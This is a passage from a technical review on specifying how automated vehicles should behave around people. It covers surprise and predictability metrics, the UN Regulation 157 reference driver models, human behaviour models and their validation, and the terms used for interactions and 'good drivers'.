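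The permitted rate is hard to choose. If the forecast is accurate, human drivers brake hard at one in a hundred such moments on a clear road, so a vehicle that drove exactly like them would regularly break the requirement. The invented limit therefore demands much steadier driving than people manage. That may be reasonable for a machine, but someone has to decide whether it is.

Testing is also slow. If violations occur independently, a team would need to drive about 30,000 km in the scenario class without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 10,000 km. Simulation could cover this distance faster, if the simulated following drivers and pedestrians are realistic.

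The requirement can be verified, since two teams using the same recordings and model would reach the same result. But until someone supplies the human data, a vehicle could meet the requirement and still surprise people.

### Extending controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 already accounts for human reactions. Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how controllable it is. Controllability means how likely the driver is to avoid the harm by reacting in time, rated from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The three ratings together determine how rigorous the safety work has to be. At Level 4 there may be no driver to react, so the controllability rating loses its original meaning.

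*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes splitting controllability in two for driverless vehicles. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, but the proposal is the authors' own, not the company's.

Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback in time when its main system fails, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. Engineers can measure it by introducing faults and recording how often the manoeuvre succeeds and how long it takes. They then assign a class from T0 (best) to T3. Under the proposal, they also compare the class the vehicle was designed to meet with the class that tests support, because a truck designed to pull over can't do so if the shoulder is blocked.

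Predictability is the extent to which affected road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do "before they must commit to their own response". This is a better target than "do not surprise", because it includes a deadline. A pedestrian who works out that a car is going to stop only after jumping back has worked it out too late. The proposal measures predictability in four ways:

- **Conformity** is the probability that a path drawn at random from the reference forecast would be at least as unlikely as the one the vehicle took. In the worked example, hard braking would score 0.01 on the clear road and 0.10 near the pedestrian.
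- **Clarity of intent** is 1 when an observer has no doubt what the vehicle is going to do and 0 when all the options seem equally likely. An observer who is 90% sure that a car will yield, where the only alternative is that it goes first, gives a score of 0.53.
- **Signal consistency** covers how long the turn signal comes on before the vehicle moves sideways, and how often signals and movements conflict.
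- **Kinematic surprise** counts sudden jolts, hard braking or drifting for which there is no explanation.

An observer who is 90% sure of the wrong intention produces the same clarity-of-intent score as one who is 90% sure of the right one. The proposal therefore adds a separate check that the observer becomes confident of the vehicle's true intention early enough to respond.

The exception within kinematic surprise is more debatable. Shinde and colleagues excuse abrupt braking if there is an "observable or validated explanation", such as a pedestrian hidden from view. Excusing the stop is right for safety, but the driver behind may not be able to see the pedestrian either and will still be surprised. The measure therefore mixes whether the vehicle had a good reason to brake with whether others could anticipate the braking. A team that wants to know both should record them separately.

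The worst of the four results sets a predictability class from P0 (best) to P3. To combine this with transferability, engineers take the number of the T class and add 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2, or 2 for P3, up to a maximum of 3. A vehicle with an excellent fallback (T0) that is systematically hard to predict (P3) would get a combined rating of C2. The authors list taking the worse of the two classes as an alternative, which would give C3. They prefer adding because evidence about fallbacks is easier to collect and more certain. This is convenient for engineers, but it doesn't make unpredictability any less dangerous to a cyclist. The authors call the rule illustrative, and the combined rating would only supplement the standard's own rating.

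When discussing driving datasets, the paper also mentions in passing two distances for comparing a vehicle's path with normal human driving, the L2 norm (the straight-line difference between the paths) and KL divergence. Neither is among the four measurements, and the paper gives no limit for either that a team could test against.

The paper also reports no validation. The authors did not apply the measures to a vehicle, and they leave the thresholds and the comparison with human observers to future work. For now, the paper's most useful part is probably its list of what a team must declare before its results count as evidence, which is much the same list that the worked example needed. It includes the type of observer, how far ahead the forecast looks (typically three to five seconds in cities), the data behind the forecast, how the team checked its accuracy, and how it rejects situations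 unlike those data.

They also warn that developers who train a vehicle to score well on a measure of predictability can't then use that score as independent evidence that people find the vehicle predictable, because the vehicle may only have learned to satisfy the measure.

### Evidence from drivers and crashes

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested an automated vehicle's behaviour on other drivers more directly. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* is about software that predicts how nearby humans will respond and plans accordingly. Developers usually judge such software by collisions, speed and smoothness, often in tests with simulated humans. The Delft framework also evaluates people's experience and has four parts: how the interaction affects people (for example, whether they feel safe), how they perceive the vehicle,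 how much effort the interaction takes, and how well the vehicle performs.

To try it out, the researchers put 20 participants, in ten pairs, into a virtual-reality driving simulator. Most were students and researchers at the university. In each trial, one vehicle drove on a highway and another joined from a ramp. Participants drove in four conditions, on the highway or on the ramp, and met either their partner or an automated vehicle. After ten practice runs, they completed each condition ten times in random order. The researchers told them they would only meet each other, but gave the automated vehicles different colours so that participants could describe them afterwards.

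The automated vehicle did fairly well by the usual measures. The two automated conditions had 11 collisions in total and the two human conditions had 3, with 200 trials in each condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions the study could easily have missed a real difference. Who went first also differed only slightly between the automated and human conditions.

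The automated vehicle did worse on the human measures. Participants spent significantly longer looking at it than at a human-driven one, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. Using buttons on the steering wheel, they also reported feeling safe less often after merging with it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed a difference between the coloured cars, and one described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour". Of those 13, seven said they became more cautious and five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. The same unpredictable car can thus make some drivers hang back and others accelerate, which in turn makes the drivers harder for the car to predict.

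The study tested one published controller, which the researchers had to modify and retune, so it is weak evidence about automated vehicles in general. The simulator had no mirrors, the headsets tired people, and the question about colours may have prompted participants to remember differences. The study does show that a vehicle can pass the usual tests while the people around it find its behaviour hard to interpret. It did not measure surprise itself, and people may look longer at a car for other reasons.

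Crash reports cover far more driving, and earlier studies summarised in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) found that rear-end collisions were the most common type for automated vehicles. Recent data do not support surprising braking as a general explanation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often. Being struck from behind therefore makes up a large share of the cars' rear-end crashes mainly because they so rarely hit the vehicle ahead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, included other operators and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times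 that one struck them. Jang also found no sign that abrupt braking was to blame, as automated vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. This is a weak test, because a car can brake abruptly and be hit while it is still moving. Unexpected braking was a problem at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business. The US regulator, NHTSA, investigated its cars for "inappropriately hard braking" (*ODI Resume*, 2024), and The Washington Times (2024) reports that investigators found 10 collisions among 7,632 incidents. According to the recall notice quoted by GM Authority, the cars could brake unexpectedly if they wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle close behind or reacted wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. None of these sources records what the following drivers expected, so they can't show how many of the crashes were caused by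 surprise.

### Whose expectations should the forecast describe?

A forecast model's predictions can differ from what a human driver expects. The model in the Waymo paper uses an automated vehicle's sensors, while the driver behind may see little more than the back of the car. If the car hides a pedestrian from that driver, the model may assign braking a high probability while the driver thinks it very unlikely. Drivers also get distracted, and some may think automated cars are timid. More data will make a model better at predicting what cars do, but could make it a worse guide to what people expect, because people are not perfect forecasters.

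A team can check whether the model's scores match human surprise by asking people. The Delft framework describes a method from robotics in which participants predict a machine's next move, rate their confidence, and then rate how surprising the actual move was on a five-point scale. The Delft researchers did not use it in their own experiment. A team could show people recordings from its scenario class, filmed from the following driver's position, and check whether the model's scores rise with people's surprise ratings. If they do, the team has a basis for its threshold; otherwise, it should change the model before debating the threshold's value in bits.

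Expectations also differ between countries. The Delft paper notes that drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto the highway, while drivers in some other countries may not. A car that makes room would then puzzle drivers in those countries, and a threshold based on German drivers might not be suitable there.

Road users' expectations also change over time. According to several field and simulator studies that the Delft researchers review, people tend to follow automated vehicles more closely or accept shorter gaps around them, often because they assume the vehicles are predictable. If so, meeting the requirement could create a new problem, because drivers who are used to a very steady car will be more surprised when it brakes hard and will have left themselves less room to stop. The requirement would still be meaningful, but it would be expensive to maintain because a team would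 have to repeat its human studies periodically and in each region.

Bad driving habits are a more awkward problem. Where most people speed, a forecast learned from traffic will give a low probability to a car that keeps to the limit, so a vehicle designed only to minimise surprise would speed too. Shinde and colleagues recognise that human data can contain unsafe habits, and their definition of predictability does not require a vehicle to imitate average drivers. They would also allow a team to build its reference from simulated drivers who obey the rules. But a reference that leaves out the speeding no longer describes what people nearby expect, so it cannot measure their surprise.

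A team will probably do better to keep drivers' bad habits in the forecast but out of the vehicle's goals, by ranking the law and safety above avoiding surprise. The car that keeps to the speed limit will still get a high surprise score on that street. Its developers should not make it go faster, but they now know that drivers behind may approach it quickly, so they can make it slow down earlier and more gently before it turns.

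## Which models of human behaviour do such requirements need, and which are missing?

A requirement about people usually needs a model of human behaviour for at least one of three purposes. The model can supply a threshold, such as how close a car may come before people feel uneasy. It can represent people in a simulation. It can also provide a benchmark for the vehicle, so that an assessor can judge whether a capable human would have avoided the same crash. The safety engineer in the Swedish interviews thought such models were not completely in place. Models now exist for all three purposes, but researchers have tested most of them in only a few situations and on narrow groups of people.

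### Thresholds: how close is too close?

One way to find a driver's comfort zone boundary is to record when the driver brakes. *Personal space of autonomous car's passengers sitting in the driver's seat* (2018) describes two experiments by Lubbe, with 108 and 62 volunteers, in which a pedestrian unexpectedly crossed in front of the car. The experimenters measured the time to collision, the distance to the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's distance from the middle of the lane at the moment the driver braked. Drivers kept a larger zone when the pedestrian moved faster, so a requirement with one fixed distance would be too strict for some pedestrians or too loose for others. These volunteers could brake, and a passenger who can't may want more room.

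A team could never measure a separate boundary for every situation. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) propose a single measure of perceived risk for many situations. They build on an older theory that drivers respond to risk only when it exceeds a personal threshold. Such a threshold would explain why people wander within their lane instead of following its centre exactly.

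To calculate the risk, the model lays a grid over the road. Each point has a cost, which is how dangerous it would be to end up there. It also has a value from the driver's "risk field", which represents how likely the driver thinks it is that the car will be at that point in the next few seconds. The model multiplies the two and adds up the results:

perceived risk = Σ (cost × risk field)

The field is strongest at the car and fades along its predicted path. At a distance s ahead, its height is

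height = p (s − vt)²

where v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and p is a scaling constant. The field ends at the distance vt. If a driver looks three seconds ahead, the field reaches 60 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. For an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the height rises from 900p to 3,600p, so driving 50% faster makes the obstacle count four times as much. The simulated driver tries to reach a desired speed while keeping the total risk below the threshold.

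On a simulated track, the model moved away from parked cars on one side of the road and slowed down when cars were parked on both sides. A requirement to move over for an oncoming truck describes much the same behaviour, so a limit on perceived risk could in principle replace a list of such rules.

The evidence is not yet good enough to set that limit. Kolekar and colleagues took realistic parameter values from one 25-year-old man, who drove the track in a simulator ten times as he normally would and ten times at a higher speed. They compared the model with published studies of seven kinds of situation, including bends, narrow lanes and overtaking. The model reproduced the trends, such as people driving faster in wider lanes. But a requirement must specify a number, and both the costs and the threshold would have to come from measurements of many more people.

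Some developers use simpler limits. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) restricts learned driving software to actions that stay within five limits. Three cover speeding up, braking and sideways acceleration, and two cover jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. A test engineer can check all five from a recording of the car's motion.

Comfort also depends on what is happening outside the car. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people continuously rated their comfort during calm and dynamic automated driving, with and without a pedestrian. During calm driving, the pedestrian did not affect the lowest comfort ratings, and some participants said that braking in good time for the pedestrian increased their trust. Dynamic driving with a pedestrian caused the worst discomfort. A braking limit that suits an empty road may therefore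 be too loose near a crossing.

### Simulation: who goes first?

Testing an automated vehicle in simulation requires simulated people around it. Some developers replay recorded human movements, which are realistic but don't react to the vehicle. Others use models that do react, but according to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, the simple ones in common use misrepresent how people drive. Neither method can show whether a real person would have felt safe.

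The difficulty is greatest where two people must work out who goes first. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from five known behaviours of drivers and pedestrians. Drivers sometimes brake harder than they need to, which encourages a pedestrian to cross, and sometimes speed up to make clear that they won't yield. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is yielding, and also in front of one that isn't. They often start to cross before a yielding car has completely stopped.

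The researchers then combined existing psychological theories until one model reproduced all five. In the simplest version, the simulated people looked half a second ahead and weighed progress against discomfort, collision risk and priority rules. This version reproduced only the hesitation in front of a yielding car and the early start. Letting the simulated people reason about each other's intentions helped with the other kind of hesitation, but the drivers still didn't use their speed to communicate.

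They began to do so once the model looked further ahead and also considered how the other person would respond. In this version, the value of an action a is an average over what the other person might do:

value(a) = Σ P(b | a) × value(a, b)

Here P(b | a) is the probability that the other person does b if the driver does a. In an invented example, a driver who wants to let a pedestrian cross can brake gently or firmly. If the driver brakes gently, the pedestrian crosses with a probability of 0.6. The driver values this outcome at 0.5, and having to wait for a hesitant pedestrian at −0.2. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. Firm braking is less pleasant, which lowers the two values to 0.4 and −0.3, but it raises the probability of crossing to 0.9, so the total is 0.33. The driver therefore brakes firmly, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop in time.

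This version no longer reproduced the hesitation in front of a car that isn't yielding. The researchers restored it by making the pedestrian's eyesight imprecise. Overestimating the distance to a car risks being hit, while underestimating it only wastes a few seconds, so a pedestrian who is unsure slows down.

Markkula and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. In the first, 60 people in a virtual-reality laboratory decided when to cross in front of approaching cars, in 7,200 trials in all. When the car yielded, people tended to cross either early or once it had almost stopped. The model predicted this pattern only when it included both the assumption that people combine what they see with what they already expect and the assumption that they act only once enough evidence has built up in favour of moving. In the second experiment, 32 pairs met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators,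 1,280 times in all. The model predicted well how the timing and the presence of a zebra crossing affected who went first. This result is stronger because the researchers had used the laboratory data to choose between versions of the model but had not adjusted it to fit the pairs.

The model's drivers still assert their priority less strongly than real ones. With some settings, the simulated people tended to stop and never move again, so the researchers excluded the settings most prone to this. The model also covers only one driver and one pedestrian. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes a similar model for two drivers merging, which includes communication and does not assume that people are rational. A team could reasonably try such models for a single crossing or a single merge. A busy junction, where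 a cyclist, two cars and a group of pedestrians all watch each other, is much harder to model.

### Comparison: the careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

A reference driver model is a formula or simulation of a capable human driver, against which an assessor compares an automated vehicle. The best-known are in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. An annex to the regulation describes two models as guidance on which crashes a "competent and careful" human driver could have prevented.

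The simpler of the two, usually called the competent and careful driver model, can only brake. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver does not notice this until the centre of that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of the lane it is leaving. The simulated driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The simulated driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

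Suppose that an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 24 km/h moves into its lane. The automated car is closing the gap at 10 metres per second. If the gap is 25 metres when the other car passes the 0.375-metre mark, the reference driver would respond like this:

| Event | Time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The other car passes the 0.375 m mark | 0 s | 25.0 m |
| The reference driver has judged the risk | 0.40 s | 21.0 m |
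| Braking starts, with a time to collision of 1.35 s | 1.15 s | 13.5 m |
| Braking reaches full strength | 1.75 s | 8.0 m |
| The two cars are travelling at the same speed | 2.77 s | 4.0 m |

The reference driver avoids the crash with four metres to spare, so the crash counts as preventable. If the initial gap had been less than about 21 metres, the reference driver would have hit the other car, and the crash would count as unpreventable under this model.

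The main text of the regulation also has a simpler rule for cut-ins, and the two don't quite agree. An automated vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide and moving sideways at 1 m/s, the reference driver would need about 13.2 metres at that point. With a gap of 12.5 metres, the automated vehicle would have to avoid a crash that the reference driver could not. This is consistent with the annex, which expects automated vehicles to prevent some crashes that humans can't.

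A more serious problem is that the reference driver always takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, however fast the other car moves across. With the same lanes and cars, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s would be 0.1 metres over the line when braking starts, while one swerving at 2 m/s would be 1.8 metres over it and fully in the lane.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) checked both UN models against real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking, let that driver's car continue at a constant speed, and had each model take over. With no braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

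The competent and careful driver model braked in 34 of the events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across the 34. It crashed in three, and in each of those the other car had moved sideways relatively fast. In three of the four events where the model never braked, the other car sped up while cutting in, so the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds. None of these ended in a crash. Worked cases like the one above, in which both cars hold their speed, leave out such acceleration. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) raises a similar concern about the regulation as a whole, because the regulation reduces each type of scenario to a few parameters without examining that choice.

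The annex's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

If the reference driver reacts too slowly, an automated vehicle can match it and still crash where an ordinary person would not. An overly cautious reference driver can make crashes that no human could have prevented look preventable, and a vehicle that copied its early braking might annoy passengers and confuse drivers behind. Olleja and colleagues suggest making the models respond to urgency, for example by including the other car's sideways speed, or basing the reaction on comfort zone boundaries. They also point to a newer Waymo model in which a driver reacts when events violate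 expectations, which is the idea behind the surprise measures.

The study probably overstates how well people drive. The researchers chose near-crashes, so every driver in the sample had avoided a crash, and they excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event. The results show that the competent and careful driver model sometimes performs worse than an attentive driver who avoided a crash. They can't show how often the model would have avoided crashes that real drivers had, and the researchers want future tests to include crashes.

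### Why a convincing model can still be wrong

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) explains why it can be misleading to check a driver model by measuring how far its path is from the path a person actually drove. If a person overtakes a lorry with a metre to spare and the model passes just over a metre closer, the model has predicted a crash even though the error in distance is small.

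They recommend first checking whether the model's manoeuvre matches the person's, and only then checking how the model carries it out, for example how much room it leaves. They tried this on a driver model replicated from an influential automated-vehicle controller, which the Delft researchers later adapted for their merging experiment. The model learns from a recording how much a driver cares about speed, lane position, the edge of the road and other vehicles.

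The recordings were drone videos of 5,581 lane changes on German highways. For 3,279 of these, the learning procedure produced a simulated driver. Siebinga and colleagues tested each one in the same situation it had learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of where the nearby vehicles would go. Only 40.2% changed lanes as the human had. Another 26.7% hit a vehicle, 18.1% stayed behind the car in front, and 15.0% left the road. Those that did change lanes left smaller safety margins than the humans had.

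The procedure failed completely on the other 2,302 recordings. In 97% of these, it seemed to be moving towards a reward for straying from the driver's own preferred speed. Such a reward may have fitted the recordings, but it makes no sense as a description of what a driver wants. The model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of its failures, and one poor model doesn't discredit the rest. But researchers had already built a vehicle controller around this type of model without checking it against real traffic.

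In *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) found that drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of oncoming traffic took longer to respond when the oncoming car was further away in time, but not when it was further away in distance. A driver model with one fixed reaction time could therefore match the average response time and still respond too early or too late in most individual cases.

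Rare behaviour is the hardest to check because ordinary recordings contain so little of it. This matters for traffic simulators that learn from recordings. Markkula and colleagues warned in 2023 that training such models to stay close to human paths does not guarantee that they will interact like humans. By September 2026, simulators of this kind also accounted for comfort, but according to *Comfort by Construction* they measured or penalised it after the fact. A simulator can produce the right overall amount of hard braking but in the wrong places, such as on an empty road instead of near a child at the kerb, and an overall score would not reveal this.

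Asking people whether a simulated driver seems human is a useful extra check, but a crude one. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), only 75% of participants recognised a real human driver as human, while two of the models each scored 62.5% and a simple rule-based model scored 12.5%. Participants noticed details such as a sudden turn of the wheel at the start of a lane change. However, a model that looks natural in an ordinary lane change may still behave wrongly in an emergency.

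The best test of a model is a situation that was not used to tune it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, whose model simulates drivers who react as surprise builds up, partly meets this standard. The paper compares the model with human data from three kinds of conflict, but the parameters were set by hand to match two of them. The same values were used for both, which is harder than tuning the model separately for each. Independent checks would also help, because much of the work on these models comes from overlapping teams at Delft, Leeds and Chalmers. Bärgman, who helped to test the UN models, also co-wrote the Swedish interview studies.

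### Which people and situations are missing

The most obvious gap is the lack of variety among the people studied. One young man supplied the parameters for the risk field. The people in the virtual-reality crossing experiment were aged 19 to 36 and had all lived in the UK for at least a year. In the near-crash study, 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. A threshold from any of these studies may not suit a 75-year-old, who may need more time to decide whether to cross.

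*Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (Connected Automated Driving, August 2026) reported that BERTHA, an EU-funded project, had developed driver models meant to represent the diversity of human driving. The article lists personal preferences and cultural influences among the factors that affect how people drive. The active inference study also provides some evidence from two continents, with braking data from the United States and Africa. Before using any such model for a requirement, a team should check that the model's data include the people the requirement is meant to protect, and that the model predicts differences between groups as well as average behaviour.

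Models also need to allow for people changing their behaviour around automated vehicles, for example by following them more closely. *In the driver's mind* (2024) already models how drivers decide whether to overtake when the oncoming vehicle is automated. But most studies of drivers meeting automated vehicles have used simulated vehicles that follow a fixed program and don't respond to the driver. These studies can show how people first react to an automated vehicle, but not what they learn from one that responds to them, such as that it always gives way if they push in.

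According to the Delft framework paper, studies of drivers are scarcer than studies of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, who are the subject of most research on how people behave around automated vehicles. Work on the timing of their decisions also continues, for example in *Knowing When to Move* (2026). However, Markkula and colleagues tested their pedestrian models in laboratories, where participants could not be hit, whereas the researchers who examined the UN models could use real near-crashes.

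Cyclists seem to be the least well served, as none of the models described here simulates a cyclist's own decisions. Olleja and two colleagues have proposed using comfort zone boundaries in a reference driver that overtakes a cyclist, but this models the driver. A team could use it to help decide how much room to leave when passing, but not to determine whether the cyclist expected to be overtaken or was about to swerve around a pothole.

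## Which shared terms are missing, and what has been proposed to supply them?

A driver model can help a team decide how much room to leave a cyclist, but the people who write, build and test the requirement also need to agree on what its words mean, and often they don't. "Human factors", "interaction", "predictable" and "good driver" each have several definitions, and which one a team uses can affect whether a vehicle passes a test. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions, lists of driving abilities, and formal ways to write down how a vehicle should behave. These make claims easier to compare, but they don't set the limit a vehicle has to meet.

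### Confusion over names

The term "human factors" causes trouble. In a survey by the Gothenburg group, one respondent complained that user-experience research and interface design had "thoroughly contaminated" how people see the field. According to this respondent, companies hear the term and think of a designer, and overlook people trained in cognition and ergonomics who also have technical knowledge. Such a company may hire someone to improve its screens but nobody to work out how close the car can pass a lorry. The two fields do overlap, though, and the survey's 31 respondents rated user-experience teams as the most effective place to put a human-factors expert.

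Companies also lack agreed names for kinds of requirement. When the group interviewed 13 professionals, a software developer at a vehicle maker said "we don't have a standardized taxonomy". At a workshop of about 30 specialists, one participant wrote that human factors belonged at a high level of the breakdown, and another wrote "feature requirements". When the researchers asked, they found that both meant the same thing. An engineer searching a requirements database under one name may miss everything that a colleague filed under the other.

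These are isolated remarks, and the group did not trace any vehicle fault to them. The effect on tests is easier to show.

### When are two road users interacting?

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) found in *Defining interactions* that researchers in traffic safety, game theory, sociology and linguistics had all studied how road users deal with each other but used conflicting terms. One safety researcher, for example, called an encounter an interaction only if the road users were on a collision course and someone had to act to prevent a crash.

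Markkula and co-authors start instead from the concept of a space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. The road users need not be on a collision course yet. An interaction occurs when the conflict influences the behaviour of at least two of them. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver neither slows down nor looks, only the pedestrian has adapted, so there is no interaction.

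Others use the word more loosely. *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving in Mixed Urban Traffic* (2025) requires only that one road user's actions depend on what another does or seems about to do, so the waiting pedestrian would count.

To see how this affects a test, suppose a requirement allows pedestrians to step back in at most 5% of interactions with an automated car. In an invented record of 100 encounters, a pedestrian steps back in four, and all four count as interactions under every definition.

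| What counts as an interaction | Encounters that count | Share in which the pedestrian steps back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one road user adapts to the other | 100 | 4% | Pass |
| Both adapt | 40 | 10% | Fail |
| They are on a collision course and somebody must act | 10 | 40% | Fail |

The two-way definition also excludes encounters in which a car fails to notice a waiting pedestrian and drives on, because the car has not adapted. A team testing for such failures can instead count space-sharing conflicts, which don't depend on how the car responds.

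Even then, observers may disagree. Markkula and co-authors describe a driver who sees a pedestrian looking at a phone while approaching the road. The driver sees an obvious conflict, the pedestrian sees none, and a bystander who thinks the pedestrian has noticed the car may see only a potential one. Testers therefore have to state who judges the situation and from what data. Brake lights and recorded paths are often enough, but some cases need eye-movement data.

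Engineers have begun to build on the two-way definition. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, adopts it and concludes that drivers on different arms of a junction usually aren't interacting when a traffic light controls who goes. *InterHub* (2024) turns it into a formal rule for finding interactions in driving data, and rates interactions as more intense the more the vehicles have to change their motion.

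Simpler rules may not capture what people mean by "interaction". For *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets* (2022), 24 people with a background in automated driving and automotive engineering rated the amount of interaction in 20 traffic scenes. The number of road users who were near a chosen road user or about to cross its path correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.34). A more elaborate computed score matched them significantly better.

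Markkula and co-authors also classify what road users do in a conflict. People move, signal how they are going to move, or ask others to move. They do the same with perception: they look, show that they have seen something, or ask for attention. They may also express thanks or annoyance. One action can belong to several types, since a car that slows for a pedestrian both changes its own movement and signals that it will yield. The signal need not be deliberate, so a car slowing down to park may also seem to be giving way. (*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) sorts behaviour by strategy instead, with categories such as adherence, relinquishment, violation and deadlock.)

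The classification is a useful checklist for people writing requirements. For example, a requirement to stop at crossings covers the car's movement but may leave out how a pedestrian can tell that the car has detected them.

### Predictable cars and good drivers

"Predictable" can mean that a car obeys the traffic rules, that it does what local drivers usually do, or that it makes its intentions clear. At a roundabout where local drivers routinely ignore the rules, a car can't both obey the rules and drive as the locals do. Each meaning also needs a different test. An engineer can check a recording against the traffic code, but needs a forecast based on local traffic to check the car against local habits, and human observers to check whether its intentions are clear. Shinde and colleagues' definition, which requires that people can anticipate the car before committing to a response, is closest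 to what a pedestrian needs.

Definitions of a good driver differ even more. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) describes one as a human "who follows the rules in a predictable manner". The reference models in UN guidance describe a competent and careful driver by the driver's response to specific dangers, such as a car cutting in. A third definition, "roadmanship", is driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to those that others create.

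An everyday case shows how they differ. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has a meeting to get to. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. If the car overtakes, it fails a test based on traffic rules. The UN models for cut-ins don't cover the situation. Under a test based on roadmanship, the car might pass whether it overtakes or stays behind, depending on how safely it carries out either choice.

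The specialists consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the law when the situation seemed to justify it. They differed on how flexible to be. Several treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline. One would let a car exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic if keeping to the limit were riskier, but wanted it to follow the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers don't.

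From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derived 13 categories of reasons for how an automated vehicle should behave:

- obeying regulations, being seen as fair and courteous, and adapting to local norms
- minimising risk, managing interactions with people, and treating people equally
- comfort, public acceptance, efficiency, and care for the environment
- constant monitoring of the road, clear handovers, and not relying on a driver to stay alert.

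They also recorded who each reason belonged to, such as a lawmaker, an occupant or another road user, and whether it concerned broad values, trip planning, manoeuvres or moment-to-moment control. They kept each behaviour separate from its justification, so "slow down near pedestrians" is one entry and "protect vulnerable road users" is another. Requirements writers could usefully separate the two in the same way, because a later team can then change the behaviour without losing the reason for it.

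The categories are more useful as prompts for a team than as a finished scheme, because five of the 13 rest on one specialist each and some overlap, such as comfort and public acceptance. Twelve of the 18 participants were academics, and the researchers found the first participants through their own networks, so the study can't show how much weight the public would give to matters such as courtesy or local customs.

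### From a traffic rule to a specified behaviour

A team that has collected such expectations still has to turn them into instructions without losing track of where they came from. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. Software can check the ontology for contradictions.

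One proposed method distinguishes norm behaviour from target behaviour. Norm behaviour is what is generally expected on legal, social and ethical grounds. These expectations may conflict. For example, a passenger may want the car to stop only when a crash is imminent, while a pedestrian wants it to slow down early. Target behaviour is what the car shall do in a particular scenario, after the developers have resolved such conflicts.

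Two linked ontologies hold the details. One describes the surroundings, including lanes, signs and road users. The other describes behaviour and contains the sources of each expectation, the relevant facts, the car's mission, and its possible manoeuvres, such as keeping its lane and stopping. A grid of 12 zones around the car connects the two by recording where things are.

The worked example starts from section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation, which requires drivers to let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. The researchers first analyse the rule as a German lawyer would, by asking which duties apply, setting out what the law requires, comparing this with the scenario, and stating the result. An official guideline says which markings and sign indicate a crossing, but the scenario doesn't specify what makes an intention foreseeable, so the researchers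 record an assumption that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it.

They then write the result as a chain of formal rules. In plain English, the main steps are:

1. If the crossing markings are in the zone ahead, the car has detected them.
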